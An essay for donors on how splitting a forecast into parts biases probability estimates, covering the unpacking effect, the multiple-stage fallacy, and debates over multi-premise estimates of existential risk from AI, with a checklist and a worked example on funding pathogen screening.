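Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory* that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. People tend to give a higher probability to death from "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to death from "an accident", though the event is the same. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. Unpacking the alternatives to an event also lowers the probability people give to the event itself. The experiments they report confirmed the theory's main predictions, and the effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

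*Medicine in words and numbers* tested unpacking with medical diagnoses. Participants read descriptions of three cases and judged how likely each possible diagnosis was, using words, numbers or both. Some saw a short list with two named diagnoses and "other", while the rest saw a longer list that divided "other" into separate diagnoses. The reported statistics imply about 85 participants.

The diagnoses in each list excluded one another and covered every possibility, so the answers should have added up to 100%. They added up to more in all three cases, with both lists and every kind of answer scale, and the excess was significantly larger with the longer list. The participants' answers were therefore inconsistent, but the result doesn't show which list gave the more accurate probability for any one diagnosis.

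A donor who lists twelve possible catastrophes and estimates the chance of each may reach a higher total than if she had estimated existential risk as a whole. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns about arguments of this form. Suppose someone lists ten independent ways a disaster could happen and gives each a modest 5% chance, which makes the chance of at least one about 40%. If the true figure for each is 1%, the chance of at least one is under 10%.

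*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a model that can explain both errors. In the simplest version, a person imagines N cases, counts how often the event happens and then moves the answer towards 50%. On average the judgement is

(N × p + α) / (N + 2α),

where p is the true probability and α sets how strongly the person favours middling answers. With N = 10 and α = 1, chosen here for illustration, someone judges a 5% event at 12.5% and a 98% event at 90%. Each judgement is only moderately wrong, but the errors build up as the number of parts grows.

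| Number of parts | Judged total for alternatives that really add up to 100% | True chance that every step succeeds, at 98% each | Judged chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 81% |
| 5 | 125% | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 167% | 82% | 35% |

The model was built to explain judgements like those in the alternatives column. It fits the findings that the excess grows with the number of parts and that, on average, it disappears when only two alternatives cover every case. The steps columns apply the same formula to a chain, where it produces the multiple-stage fallacy even though the person has left nothing out.

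People who don't split a question make mistakes too. In the well-documented conjunction effect, they rate two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* disputes the usual view that this is irrational, but not that it happens. People may also fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of events that really are independent. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help to explain this. The steps of most everyday plans depend on one another, so a person who doesn't multiply is often closer to the truth.

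### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI divides the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each assuming the ones before it. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2023) compares his probabilities with those of a group of superforecasters.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 80% |
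| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% |

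The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their median answers for each premise. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy, but it could also result from using medians, because the median answer for each premise may come from a different person.

The forecasts that individuals made before discussing the questions are more informative. Most of the 21 forecasters gave an overall figure close to the product of their six answers, which suggests that they calculated it by multiplying. If so, those figures can't be used to check the multiplication. Two forecasters gave overall figures far above their products. One gave 15% when the premises multiplied to 0.4%, and the other gave 5% when the premises multiplied to 0.007%. For those two, the choice between multiplying and estimating directly matters more than any single premise.

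A differently worded question led to a higher estimate. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by then. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six medians. The later deadline could explain part of the difference. We can't tell from these figures whether splitting makes forecasts more accurate, because nobody yet knows the outcome.

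Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argues that the number of premises largely determined Carlsmith's answer. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each of n premises a probability near 50%, so the product will be near 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. That is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. The effect was smaller in Soares's own quick estimates, which gave a 77% chance of catastrophe with three premises and 69% with six.

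Soares suggests also splitting the opposite conclusion, that humanity will survive. He imagines someone who thinks survival requires that humanity has at least 20 years to prepare, that alignment is fairly easy, and that researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that this assumes all three conditions are necessary, when humanity might survive without one of them. His objection is sound, and people make the same objection to long arguments for catastrophe.

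In response to the broader criticism, Carlsmith argues that some arguments do have many independent parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. The skill lies in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are. If several premises depend on one cause, he recommends making that cause a premise. In the Trump case, a forecaster could have asked whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then estimated his chances if he was and if he wasn't. A donor can handle shared premises the same way, by using scenarios that differ on them.

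The argument resumed over the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog divided the book's case into five stages and multiplied their probabilities, which he put at 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He defended the method by saying that he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied that a person can state that assumption and still not adjust enough for it.

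Harms gives the example of someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI one year at a time. Giving each year a 99% chance, which sounds generous for a distant year such as 2093, leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred years. Here too the result depends heavily on the number of stages, but more stages make it more pessimistic.

He also points out that the estimate leaves out some routes to catastrophe, including people using AI to kill or disempower everyone. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put about 8% on catastrophes of that kind. If these don't overlap with the risks already counted, the total is around 10.6%, about four times the 2.6% product. The 2.6% may be a fair estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, but it would badly mislead a donor who wants to know the danger from AI as a whole.

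### A checklist for donors

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The product is far from what she would have guessed | Estimate the whole before the parts, then look for the reason they differ |
| Her figure for a late step would be the same if she had never heard of the earlier ones | State each credence as conditional, and imagine that the earlier steps have already come true |
| One fact would change several of her answers | Make that fact a premise and estimate the rest with and without it |
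| The plan would still be good if one claim were false | Add the other routes to the same choice |
| All her figures lie between 30% and 80% | Ask whether any step is nearly certain or nearly impossible |
| The favoured plan has eight parts and its rival has one | Split the rival as finely, or compare both as wholes |
| A list of alternatives adds up to more than 100% | Combine the smaller ones and estimate them again as a group |

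Suppose the donor is considering spending her $10 million on pathogen screening this decade, and first guesses that there is a 40% chance that this is her best option. She then gives 80% to existential risk as the target, and 60% each to engineered pandemics as the risk to work on, screening as the method and this decade as the time. Multiplying these gives only 17%.

She notices that she judged the method and the timing without assuming that pandemics were the right risk to work on. If they are, she thinks screening is 80% likely to be the best method and this decade 85% likely to be the right time, which raises the product to 33%. She also sees that screening might be her best option even if existential risk is the wrong target, because it would stop ordinary epidemics too. She adds 5% for that possibility, for a total of 38%.

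The total is now close to her first guess, but that doesn't prove either figure right. She could have adjusted the parts until the total matched what she already believed. A safer procedure is to write down the reason for each change before working out the new total, and to look as hard for reasons to lower the total as for reasons to raise it.

She could also ask separately whether hospitals will cooperate, whether the tests will work and whether governments will act on the results, but only if a bad answer to one of these would make her fund air filters instead.
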